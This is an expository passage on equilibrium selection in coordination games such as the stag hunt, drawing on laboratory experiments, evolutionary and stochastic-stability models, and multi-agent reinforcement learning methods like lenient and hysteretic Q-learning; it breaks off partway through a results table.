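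A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts hare whatever the partner does. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 3, the partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least an even chance that the partner hunts hare. The expected payoff from stag is then at most 1.5, compared with 3 from hare, so this hunter also chooses hare. Hunters with slightly lower estimates face nearly the same odds. If the errors are uniformly distributed, everyone with an estimate above about 2.86 should hunt hare. But then a hunter just below 2.86 also has a nearly even chance of meeting a hare hunter, which lowers the cutoff to about 2.74, and repeating the argument lowers it further.

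The chain of reasoning stops at 1.5, where a hare is worth no more than an even chance of a shared stag. A second chain starts from hunters who estimate the hare's value at less than 0, and so always hunt stag, and it also ends at 1.5. Hunters therefore choose hare when their estimate is above 1.5 and stag when it is below. When the true value is 2, both estimates are at least 1.9, so both hunters choose hare, even though each can be certain that a shared stag would be worth more to them.

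This result requires players to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning and to believe that extreme payoffs are possible. People's behaviour seems to match it only loosely. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* compares private uncertainty about payoffs with uncertainty about how many people are playing. Uncertainty about the number of players had a larger effect on people's choices, and their behaviour under it was closer to the theory.

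Independent learners cannot reason this way, but training on varied payoffs could lead them to the same outcome. Agents would soon learn to hunt hare wherever it appeared to be worth more than 3. Agents with slightly lower estimates would then keep meeting hare hunters and learn to hunt hare too, so the cutoff would gradually fall.

### Large groups and fixed pairs

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), whose design Crawford describes in full. In each round, students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only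 $0.10. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is a strict equilibrium, and payoff dominance selects the one where everyone chooses 7.

The students' efforts varied widely at first but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so choosing 7 could never earn a student less than choosing a lower number. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost returned, effort collapsed faster than before, with 84% at the lowest level within five rounds.

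The experimenters then put some of the same students into pairs, using the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

Group size matters so much because people in a large group can each be quite likely to cooperate and still all have good reason not to. Suppose people choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff if the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner must choose 7 at least half the time. With 15 others choosing independently, each must do so more than 95% of the time. In a stag hunt with the running payoffs, where every hunter is needed, the threshold rises from 67% with two hunters to 97% with 16.

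Group size hinders coordination less when one person cannot ruin the result. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, usually in groups of nine. Crawford reports that nearly every group converged within ten rounds to the equilibrium set by its first median, and that these first medians varied considerably. Neither payoff dominance nor a preference for safety explains this pattern, which looks much more like the behaviour of gradient learners.

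### What predicts play in the stag hunt

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 970 people in 90 sessions. Participants could not communicate and changed partners between rounds. Hare was risk-dominant in most of the games.

Neither criterion predicted play reliably. By the eighth round, the share of people hunting stag ranged from 0% to 100% across games. Most people hunted stag in the two games where it was risk-dominant. But in some games where hare was risk-dominant, sessions also ended with everyone hunting stag.

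A better predictor was the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still the better choice. This tolerance is 1/3 in the running game. Dal Bó and colleagues call it the size of stag's basin of attraction, but it describes one player's beliefs, so it differs from the 2/9 of starting points that lead two plain gradient learners to stag. In a similar game from the pooled data, with a tolerance of 0.31, 73% of the 90 players hunted stag in the first round and 53% in the eighth.

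Games with the same tolerance can still produce very different behaviour. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three games in which stag was the better choice only if the partner hunted it more than 80% of the time. The games differed in the optimisation premium, which is how much more the better action earns than the worse one. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. In the eighth round, 31% hunted stag in the game with the largest premium relative to the gain from coordinating, and 55% in the middle one. For the game with the smallest premium, Dal Bó and colleagues give a pooled figure of 71%, which includes 64 people who played the same game in another experiment. One reading is that people learn to play hare faster when mistakes cost them more.

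A later experiment casts doubt on the explanation. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* notes that the three games also differed in the ratio of stag's payoff range to hare's. Raising the premium with this ratio fixed did not change how often people made each choice, but changing the ratio with the premium fixed shifted choices sharply.

To get a wider spread of games, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 70 people played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60. The other payoffs varied. Five of the games show the pattern:

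| Hare beside a stag hunter | Lone stag hunter | Doubt that stag tolerates | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

In the row with 0.33, which has the same threshold as the running game, stag nearly disappeared. In the row with 0.53, stag was risk-dominant, but most players still ended up hunting hare. The first row has the lowest tolerance of the five, yet half the players were still hunting stag at the end, perhaps because a lone stag hunter lost only 20 points.

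People in these experiments were responding to uncertainty about what the others would do, not to a dislike of risk. In a parallel treatment, the points were chances of winning a fixed $35 prize, so maximising average points was optimal whatever a person's attitude to risk, and people played much the same way.

Whether people played one game or 16 at a time mattered more. Groups that played just one of the games at a time hunted stag considerably more often, and in one game where hare was risk-dominant, the share of stag hunters rose to a high level with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that playing 16 games at once was harder, but the number of options does not seem to be the cause, since adding three more actions to a single game changed behaviour little. The payoffs were identical, so a criterion based only on the payoff table cannot explain such a difference.

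Repeated prisoner's dilemmas show a similar pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette analysed fifteen earlier papers and found that cooperation was rare when permanent defection was risk-dominant against a strategy that cooperates until the first defection. In those games, cooperation hardly varied with the tolerance for doubt. When the cooperative strategy was risk-dominant, cooperation increased with the tolerance. In Skyrms's Trigger example, which has a threshold of 2/3, permanent defection is risk-dominant.

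### Groups that left a bad equilibrium

People can escape a bad equilibrium after settling into it. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), participants played employees of a firm, and their pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. The reward for coordinating was low at first, and effort typically fell to an inefficient level. Coordination improved when the experimenters raised the reward, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Once a group had reached a higher effort level, cutting the reward again had little effect.

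The extra money more likely worked by giving everyone a reason to expect the others to try again than by making effort more profitable. If profit had been the reason, a larger increase should have had a larger effect. Two gradient learners that always hunt hare would not respond to such an increase. Even if the shared stag were worth 30, their slope would still be −2, because neither ever meets a partner who hunts stag.

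The lasting gains seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which effort collapsed as soon as its cost returned. The difference may lie in what people learned about each other. When effort was free, seeing others choose 7 gave people no evidence that those others would choose it at a cost. In the firms, high effort remained risky even with the higher reward, so members of a group that reached it had some evidence that the others would take that risk.

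Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, avoided the collapse by building up large groups gradually. He started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and added newcomers until each group had twelve people. Some of these groups kept up high effort at a size where groups that start large almost always fail. It mattered that newcomers knew the group's history before they joined, because this gave them reason to expect high effort, and the existing members could count on them having that reason. An untrained learner has no such history. If it chose between efforts 7 and 1 at random, then under the payoffs of the 1990 experiment the other members would do no better on average with 7 than with 1, and a second such newcomer would make 1 the better choice for all of them.

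People can also show what they expect by paying for a place in the game. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play the median-effort game, and this helped the players coordinate. The most anyone could earn in a round was $1.30 at a median of 7 and $1.20 at a median of 6. Someone who paid $1.25 for a round could profit only if the median was 7, and the other players could infer this from the price.

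### What people had that simple learners lack

People in these experiments knew the payoffs before choosing, so they did not have to learn through repeated failures that joint effort has a high payoff. Many tried it at once. In the stag hunt closest to the running game, nearly three quarters of people began with stag, whereas a freshly initialised policy usually starts out choosing stag with a probability near one half. This advantage was not always enough, and stag hunting still declined in that game.

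They could also accept a loss now to change what a partner did later. In a fixed pair with both at effort 1, a student who switched to 7 gave up $0.60 in that round. If the partner followed, each earned $0.60 more in every later round, so the student recovered the loss in the next round. In a group of 15, the same student would have given up the money without raising the minimum. Crawford notes that the fixed pairs were the exception, and that people in the other treatments seemed to use past rounds mainly to predict the others, not to influence them. An independent learner never tries to influence even a single partner, because it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed and so accounts only for the $0.60 it would lose.

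## Evolutionary models of which equilibrium lasts

Most laboratory experiments on coordination run for fewer than a hundred rounds. Evolutionary game theory studies much longer periods, in which a group can leave the equilibrium it first reached and settle in another. In these models, a strategy spreads because the players who use it earn more, and the players do not reason about each other.

### Replicator dynamics

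Consider a large population of hunters who meet in random pairs, each of whom always hunts stag or always hunts hare. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. If a share x hunts stag, stag hunters earn 3x on average and hare hunters earn 2, so the average over everyone is 3x² + 2(1 − x). The share of stag hunters therefore changes at the rate

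x × (3x − average) = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

Stag spreads only when its share of the population is above the 2/3 threshold, so one third of starting shares lead to all-stag. Two agents that follow the same rule separately can start with unequal probabilities of playing stag, and 26% of their starting points led to both playing stag.

The same equation describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a learner makes its latest action more likely in proportion to the reward. Let x be the learner's probability of hunting stag, r the reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and θ a small step size. After hunting stag, x rises by θr(1 − x). After hunting hare, x falls by θrx. Since the learner hunts stag with probability x and hare with probability 1 − x, the average change is

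θx(1 − x) × (average reward from stag − average reward from hare).

If the partner hunts stag with probability y and we divide all payoffs by 3, the difference in rewards is (3y − 2)/3. This is the two-agent replicator equation, apart from a constant that affects only the speed. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that over any fixed period such learners follow the replicator path more and more closely as their steps shrink.

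The match is exact only in that limit and only for this kind of rule. With a fixed step size, each learner eventually settles by chance on a single action and repeats it forever. The softmax policy gradient is a different kind of rule and follows a different equation.

The outcome also depends on whom players compare themselves with. Suppose each hunter compares its payoff only with that of the partner it just met, and copies the partner if the partner earned more. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns 0 while the partner earns 2, so it switches to hare. A hare hunter never earns less than its partner, so it never switches. The share of stag hunters can therefore only fall, even if it starts at 99%.

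### Adding rare mistakes

Replicator dynamics cannot leave all-hare, because a strategy that nobody uses cannot grow. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, added small, persistent random disturbances and asked where the population spends its time as these become rarer. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in the limit.

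*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studied finite populations in which players can make mistakes in every period. It found that the risk-dominant equilibrium lasts in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gave a general method for finding the stochastically stable states.

In an example with 12 hunters, each hunter plays against all 11 others. At each step, one hunter picked at random reconsiders its action. It normally takes the better action given what the others are doing, but with probability ε it takes the worse one by mistake. Stag is the better action if more than two thirds of the others hunt it, which means at least 8 of the 11.

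Suppose everyone hunts hare. While fewer than 8 hunters hunt stag, anyone who reconsiders without making a mistake picks hare, so only mistakes can add stag hunters. Once 8 hunt stag, a hare hunter who reconsiders joins them, and the group can reach all-stag without another mistake. Leaving all-stag takes only 4 mistakes, because each of the 8 remaining stag hunters then sees 7 others hunting stag, one too few, and prefers hare when it reconsiders.

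The resistance of a step is the power of ε in its probability. Here that is the number of mistakes the step requires, so a correct choice has resistance 0. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps. When ε is small, only the path of least resistance between two states matters, because every other path is less likely by at least a factor of ε. The resistance from all-hare to all-stag is 8, and the resistance from all-stag to all-hare is 4.

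A game may have many states in which the group would stay if nobody made mistakes. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, restate Young's method for comparing them. An arrow runs from each such state to every other, labelled with the least resistance of any path between the two. To reach a given state from all the others, it is enough to have one arrow out of each other state, chosen so that following the arrows always leads to the given state. The lowest total resistance of any such set of arrows is that state's stochastic potential. The states with the lowest stochastic potential are the stochastically stable ones.

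With two states, each set consists of a single arrow. The stochastic potential of all-hare is therefore 4 and that of all-stag is 8, so all-hare is stochastically stable. The gap of 4 also gives the rough odds. All-hare is more frequent by a factor of the order of ε⁻⁴, which is 160,000 when ε is 0.05. (For this particular process the exact ratio is 0.95/0.05 to the fourth power, or about 130,000.)

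### How long the wait is

These odds are averages over an extremely long time. With 12 hunters and a mistake rate of 0.05, the population takes about 2,700 steps on average to go from all-stag to all-hare, and about 350 million to go back. At one step per second, the first change takes about 45 minutes and the return takes about 11 years.

Larger groups take much longer to leave all-stag. A group of 120 needs 40 mistakes to leave, and the average wait is about 3 × 10²² steps, or roughly a million billion years at the same pace. All-hare is still the only stochastically stable state, but a group this large that starts at all-stag will in practice stay there. For such groups, the starting point predicts the outcome better than stochastic stability does. The laboratory sessions in which everyone ended up hunting stag, even though hare was risk-dominant, are consistent with this.

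In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) answered that selection can be fast if players interact only with their neighbours. If the hunters are in a ring and each hunts with the two next to it, a hunter with one neighbour on stag and the other on hare averages 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare, so it picks hare. When everyone is hunting stag, one hunter may switch to hare by mistake. If that hunter reconsiders before its neighbours do, it goes back to stag. But if either neighbour reconsiders first, that neighbour also switches to hare, and the two then have no reason to go back. Hare spreads outwards from them in both directions.

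On the ring, a single mistake can be enough to move the hunters from all-stag to all-hare, however many there are. At a mistake rate of 0.05, a rough calculation suggests that hare takes over almost the whole ring by the time each hunter has reconsidered about ten times. Returning to all-stag is much harder. A hare hunter prefers stag only if both its neighbours hunt stag, so a ring of 12 needs 6 mistakes, one at every second position. Ellison's reply therefore makes stochastic stability relevant on realistic timescales, but in the stag hunt the worse equilibrium arrives sooner.

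### Mistakes that depend on the situation

The calculation also assumed that hunters make mistakes at the same rate in every state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) questions this assumption. Economists often interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment. People stuck in the worse equilibrium might experiment more, hoping to find the better one.

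Suppose the 12 hunters make mistakes at a rate of 0.05 when the group is heading for all-hare, but only 0.001 when it is heading for all-stag. Leaving all-hare still takes 8 mistakes and leaving all-stag 4, but those 4 mistakes are now less likely than the 8, so all-stag becomes more than 50 times as frequent as all-hare.

Bergin and Lipman prove that this works in general. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including permanent play of any strict equilibrium, some choice of small mistake rates makes the process with mistakes spend its time arbitrarily close to that outcome. The rates have to shrink at different speeds in different states. If the rate in one state is always a tenth of the rate in another, for example, the original selection result still holds. For all-stag to be selected in the running game, the mistake rate near all-stag has to shrink faster than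 the square of the rate near all-hare, because all-hare takes twice as many mistakes to leave.

Bergin and Lipman argue that the prediction depends on the assumption about mistakes, so anyone who relies on it needs a model of why mistakes happen. They do not claim that real mistake rates favour the better equilibrium. Mistakes are easier to model in artificial agents than in people, because a programmer chooses how the agents explore. Agents that act at random in a fixed share of rounds satisfy the equal-rates assumption, so the result in favour of hare applies to them. A programmer could instead make agents explore less as their rewards rise, but would have to know what counts as a high reward in that game.

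### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. At each step, one randomly picked player chooses a new action while the others repeat their last one. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the payoff that action would give against the others' current actions and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of noise. At a low temperature, the player almost always chooses the action with the highest payoff.

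In a potential game, the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to exp(potential/T), where T is the temperature. The stag hunt is a potential game. Adding 2 to the potential used earlier makes it 2 when both players hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag, and 0 when they differ. This doesn't change the frequencies, because only differences in potential matter. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are e⁸ for all-hare, e⁴ for all-stag and 1 for each mismatch. The players therefore both hunt hare 98% of the time, which is e⁴, or about 55, times as often as they both hunt stag.

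All-hare lasts longer because a hunter loses more by leaving it. A hunter who leaves all-stag gives up a payoff of 1, which happens in about 1.8% of reconsiderations, while one who leaves all-hare gives up 2, which happens in about 0.03%. After either mistake, the pair is about equally likely to end up at stag or at hare, so all-stag lasts about 110 steps on average and all-hare about 6,000. Lowering the temperature favors hare more strongly and makes both equilibria last longer.

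The outcome reverses if the hunters pool their catch. The potential is then the shared reward, which is 6 for all-stag, 4 for all-hare and 2 for a mismatch. At the same temperature, all-stag occurs about 3,000 times as often as all-hare. Log-linear learning can therefore find the best joint action for agents with a common reward, provided they have enough time.

Convergence time varies greatly between games. *Distributed Planning for Serving Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows* (2021), which uses log-linear learning to plan routes for teams of robots, cites potential games in which this time grows exponentially with the number of agents and others in which it grows only polynomially. It reports that log-linear learning typically finds a near-optimal solution in reasonable time, whereas the same procedure without noise sometimes ends at a very poor one.

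### Assortment, signals and choice of partners

In all the models so far in which hare wins, hunters can neither influence whom they meet nor communicate. Letting them do either can favour stag.

The simplest change is assortment, where like meets like more often than chance would produce. Suppose a hunter meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A stag hunter then meets another stag hunter with probability r + (1 − r)x, and stag spreads when this is above 2/3. The share of stag hunters required falls as r rises:

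| Probability of meeting one's own kind (r) | Share of stag hunters above which stag spreads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| above 2/3 | any |

Once r is above 1/3, stag has the larger basin of attraction. In the models with uniform mistakes, it would then also be the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. But something must produce the assortment, since hunters who meet at random have none.

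Schweizer Monat's *Trust, Signals, and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model in which each hunter sends one of two signals before acting. The signals have no prior meaning, and sending one does not reduce a hunter's payoff. A strategy specifies which signal to send and what to hunt after receiving each one. The essay reports that signals greatly enlarge the set of starting points that lead to everyone hunting stag.

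In a population of hare hunters who all send signal A, a newcomer could send B, hunt stag with anyone who also sends B, and hunt hare with everyone else. A newcomer who meets a native gets 2, the same as natives get with each other. When two newcomers meet, each gets 3. Newcomers never do worse than natives and sometimes do better, so they spread even from a tiny share. If some hare hunters already send B, however, newcomers gain only when more than two thirds of the hunters who send B respond to it by hunting stag.

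This handshake can also support some cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though much less securely. Defectors who imitate the signal earn more than the cooperators they exploit, so they take over. Cooperators who use a different signal can then spread until defectors copy that one too. According to Schweizer Monat, some cooperation persists despite this imitation, and more persists when more signals are available. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because a hunter gains nothing by luring a partner into hunting stag alone.

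In a large population, newcomers with a rare strategy can survive without losing payoff until they meet others who use it. Two independent learners lack this important advantage, because both have to discover the same handshake at the same time.

Hunters can also create assortment by choosing their partners. *Learning to Network* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2004) simulated small groups in which each member chose someone to visit each day. Members chose at random at first, then with probabilities proportional to the total payoff from their past encounters with each person. Two stag hunters who met got 1 each and hare hunters always got 0.75, so with random partners, hunting stag had the higher expected payoff only if more than 75% of them hunted stag.

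When each member's strategy was fixed, stag hunters quickly learned to visit only each other, because encounters with hare hunters gave them no payoff. One version required three hunters to cooperate and had 6 stag hunters and 6 hare hunters, all of whom gave recent encounters more weight. Within 50 rounds, the chance that a stag hunter would visit a hare hunter fell below half a percent in all 1,000 trials. Hare hunters get the same payoff whomever they meet, but they ended up mostly with each other because stag hunters stopped visiting them.

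Skyrms and Pemantle then let members change strategy as well. Each day, with some probability, a member compared how the two strategies were doing in the group and switched if the other was doing better. When this probability was 0.1, 78% of trials ended with everyone hunting hare. When it was 0.01, 71% ended with everyone hunting stag. Slow imitation gave stag hunters time to find each other and do well enough for others to copy them, whereas fast imitation led them to switch to hare while they were still meeting partners at random.

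The same pattern appeared when members learned by reinforcement both whom to play with and which strategy to use. Each group of 10 had two members strongly inclined towards stag, two strongly inclined towards hare and six with no inclination. Stag did better when members adjusted their choice of partners quickly and their strategies slowly. Reaching a good equilibrium can therefore depend on how fast agents learn about partners relative to strategies, even when every agent uses the same algorithm. This mechanism also requires a population in which agents can recognise each other and avoid some partners, so it cannot help two agents that are permanently paired.

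### Applying selection rules to sequential games

Classical selection rules such as log-linear learning were designed for games with a single payoff table. Reinforcement learning usually involves many states, and an action's value depends on what the agents will do later. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to apply the classical rules to games with a fixed number of stages.

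The method's critic estimates, for each state and stage, what every joint action is worth to each agent, including future rewards. Its actor treats these estimates as the payoff table of a small game and applies a classical rule to it. At the last stage no future rewards remain, so the table contains only immediate rewards and the classical theory applies directly. Once behaviour at that stage settles into its long-run pattern, the estimates for the previous stage settle too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage in turn. The paper proves that the policies that survive as mistakes become rare are those the classical rule would select in each state.

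The paper's experiment uses a two-stage stag hunt. If both agents choose stag at both stages, they get 3.75 each. A hare takes only one stage and is worth 2 in total, so two agents who hunt hare together get 1 each. The experiment compares two rules for the actor, with 100 trials of 10,000 updates for each rule and everything else unchanged. Under log-linear learning with slowly fading noise, play at the start of the game concentrated on hare. Under a rule due to Marden and colleagues, it concentrated on stag.

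Marden and colleagues designed this rule for agents that can observe only their own actions and payoffs, such as turbines in a wind farm. The turbines disturb each other's airflow in ways that engineers do not understand well enough to model. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and the payoff that action produced, and is in one of two "moods", content or discontent. All payoffs must lie between 0 and 1.

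A content agent usually repeats its benchmark action, but with the very small probability εᶜ it tries another one. Here ε is the experimentation rate and c is a constant larger than the number of agents. If the agent's action and payoff both match the benchmark, it stays content. If either differs, the new action and payoff become the benchmark. The agent then stays content with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ, where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent agent acts at random and becomes content after each round with the same probability ε¹⁻ᵘ, which increases with its payoff.

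When all agents are content, a single experiment can make them all discontent, so every settled outcome has the same resistance to leaving, c. For the agents to settle again, each must accept its payoff, and the resistance of this step is the number of agents minus the sum of their payoffs. The outcome with the highest total payoff is therefore the easiest to enter and no easier to leave than any other, which makes it stochastically stable whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the rule selects mutual cooperation.

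The proof needs an assumption that Marden and colleagues call interdependence. Whatever actions the agents are taking, and however they are split into two groups, each group must be able to change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions. Otherwise discontent cannot spread. In one of their examples, one agent affects another but not the reverse, and the rule can settle on an inefficient outcome.

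The running stag hunt example also breaks this assumption. A hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, so its partner's experiments cannot make it discontent. Two content hare hunters become discontent together only if both experiment, whereas one experiment can make two stag hunters discontent. With payoffs divided by 4 to fit the required range, counting resistances gives a stochastic potential of 3c + 1.5 for all-hare and 3c + 2 for all-stag. The rule selects all-hare because its potential is lower.

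A tiny change to the payoffs reverses this. If a hare hunter received 2.1 instead of 2 when its partner hunted stag, any change in the partner's choice would change the hare hunter's payoff, and the theorem would guarantee stag. In the two-stage experiment, the partner's choice does affect a hare hunter's payoff, because two hare hunters have to split what one could have had alone. The drawback of a rule that responds to such small differences is that an agent whose rewards vary at random would rarely stay content.

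The rule is also slow. With two agents, c close to 2 and ε at 0.05, a content agent experiments about once in 400 rounds. With 12 agents, c must be above 12, and each agent experiments less than once in 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Raising ε shortens the wait but weakens the preference for the best outcome. Even at 0.05 that preference is modest, since in the version of the stag hunt with 2.1, two discontent agents are only about 4.5 times as likely to settle together on stag in a given round as on hare. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (2017), which set out to measure how long rules of this family take, notes that nobody had previously analysed this rule's convergence.

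The rule is harder to apply in sequential games. Agents no longer rely on their own payoffs alone, because the critic has to observe everyone's actions and store a value for every joint action. In the foraging task with five agents and six actions, each agent's critic would store 7,776 values for every state at every stage. Interdependence must also hold in every state and at every stage. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its guarantees apply only in the limit of unlimited training, and that the version that learns from samples is still too inefficient for practical use.

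## Teams with a shared reward that settle for less

Experiments with teams rule out separate interests as the cause of a poor outcome, because all members receive the same reward. If a team settles for less than it could get, the cause must be how its members learn. In the stag hunt, hunters keep their own catch, so their separate interests could explain why they end up hunting hare.

### The climbing and penalty games

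Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of Q-learners on two small games that later researchers adopted as standard tests. In the climbing game, each agent has three actions, and both agents receive the reward in the cell where their choices meet. The last column and last row of the table below give each action's average reward against a partner who chooses at random.

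| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The team earns the most reward when both agents choose A, but A does badly on average against a random partner because it brings a penalty of 30 one time in three. C never brings a penalty and has the highest average reward for both agents. Early in training, each agent's partner chooses almost at random, so both agents learn to choose C.

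The agents can then improve slightly on the reward of 5 they get when both choose C. Agent 2 can raise it to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path. Each switch helps only if the agent's partner rarely explores, so heavy exploration would keep both agents at C. If agent 1 mostly chooses C and splits its exploration equally between A and B, agent 2 gains from switching only when agent 1 explores less than 8% of the time. Agent 1 then gains from switching only when agent 2 explores less than about 5% of the time.

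The climb ends at (B, B), a strict equilibrium that traps learners in the same way as all-hare does. An agent that tries A while its partner chooses B gets −30. If agent 2 chose only between A and B, A would be agent 1's best action only if agent 2 chose A more than about 77% of the time. If each agent tries A at random once in 100 rounds and otherwise chooses B, they get −30 about 198 times for every time they get 11.

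In the penalty game, the agents get 10 if both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, they get a penalty *k*, which is zero or negative. Every other combination gives 0. With a partner that chooses at random, A averages (10 + *k*)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks better once *k* is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. With *k* at −100, A and C average −30, and the agents are almost certain to both settle on B.

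Letting the agents see each other's actions hardly helped. Some of Claus and Boutilier's agents recorded a value for every pair of actions, so in the penalty game they could learn that two pairs gave a reward of 10. But they still chose by averaging these values over what their partner had tended to do, which ranked their actions nearly the same as before, so a team could know about a better outcome and still not reach it.

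### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An agent prefers an action because it does tolerably well with many partner actions, even though another action does best with the right one. The term comes from Wiegand's *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2004). Cooperative coevolutionary algorithms keep a separate population of candidate actions for each agent and score a candidate by teaming it with samples from the other populations.

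Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, explain the problem by picturing the team's reward as a landscape with two peaks. One is tall and narrow, where both agents must choose almost exactly right, and the other is lower and wider, where near misses reduce the reward only slightly. Random partners are more likely to land on the wide peak, so the search drifts towards it. They add that this isn't always a defect, because the wide peak is also the more robust solution and some tasks need robustness more than the highest possible reward.

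Wei and Luke (2016) write in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. A stag hunt with a shared reward shows why. Let the team's reward be 6 if both agents hunt stag, 4 if both hunt hare, *b* if only agent 1 hunts stag, and *c* if only agent 2 does. Against a partner who chooses at random, agent 1 prefers hare if *c* + 4 > 6 + *b*, and agent 2 prefers hare if *b* + 4 > 6 + *c*. Adding the two conditions gives 8 > 12, which is false, so random play cannot mislead both agents at once.

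When the hunters pool their catch in the version used earlier, both mismatches pay 2. Stag then averages 4 and hare 3 against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so two new learners that start at even odds move toward stag, even though all-hare is still an equilibrium. Pooling may not lead new learners to the best equilibrium when they have more actions to choose from, as in the climbing game.

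### Forgiving bad results

The obvious remedy is to rank actions by their best result instead of their average. For agent 1 in the climbing game, the best results are 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, which puts the actions in the right order. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning (2000) does this by raising an agent's estimate of an action when a reward exceeds the estimate, and never lowering it.

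This method fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose choosing B together gave a reward of 0 or 14 with equal probability, instead of always 7. The average would still be 7, but an agent that remembered only the best result would now rank B above A. An agent that averages its rewards would not make this mistake.

Lenient learning tries to get the benefit of both approaches by starting with the best result and moving gradually to the average. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature *T* that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

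1 − exp(−1/(θ*T*)),

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent takes account of 2% of bad results at first, 22% after 500 uses of the action and 95% after 1,000. The reasoning is that bad results early on mostly reflect the partner's inexperience, whereas later ones are more likely to reflect the action itself.

Panait and colleagues tested the idea by running a coevolutionary algorithm on a landscape with a narrow peak of 1050 and a wide peak of 950. When they scored each candidate with a single partner, the teams averaged 960, close to the wide peak. Taking the best result from ten partners raised the average to 1042. A lenient schedule, with ten partners in the first five rounds of scoring and two after that, reached 1047 for the same total number of trials.

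Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, never ignores bad results but takes a smaller step in response to them. Suppose agent 1 uses a step of 0.1 when a reward exceeds its estimate *Q* and 0.01 when the reward falls short. Against a random partner, its estimate for A settles roughly where the upward and downward steps balance:

0.1 × (11 − *Q*) = 0.01 × [(*Q* − 0) + (*Q* + 30)].

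This gives 6.7 for A, and the same calculation gives 5.4 for C and 3.3 for B. A now ranks first, and it also ranks first for agent 2.

Wei and Luke ran each of these methods 10,000 times on the climbing game and on versions of it in which some or all of the rewards were noisy but had the same averages. The table shows how many runs ended at the best pair.

| Method | No noise | Some noisy rewards | All rewards noisy |
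|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
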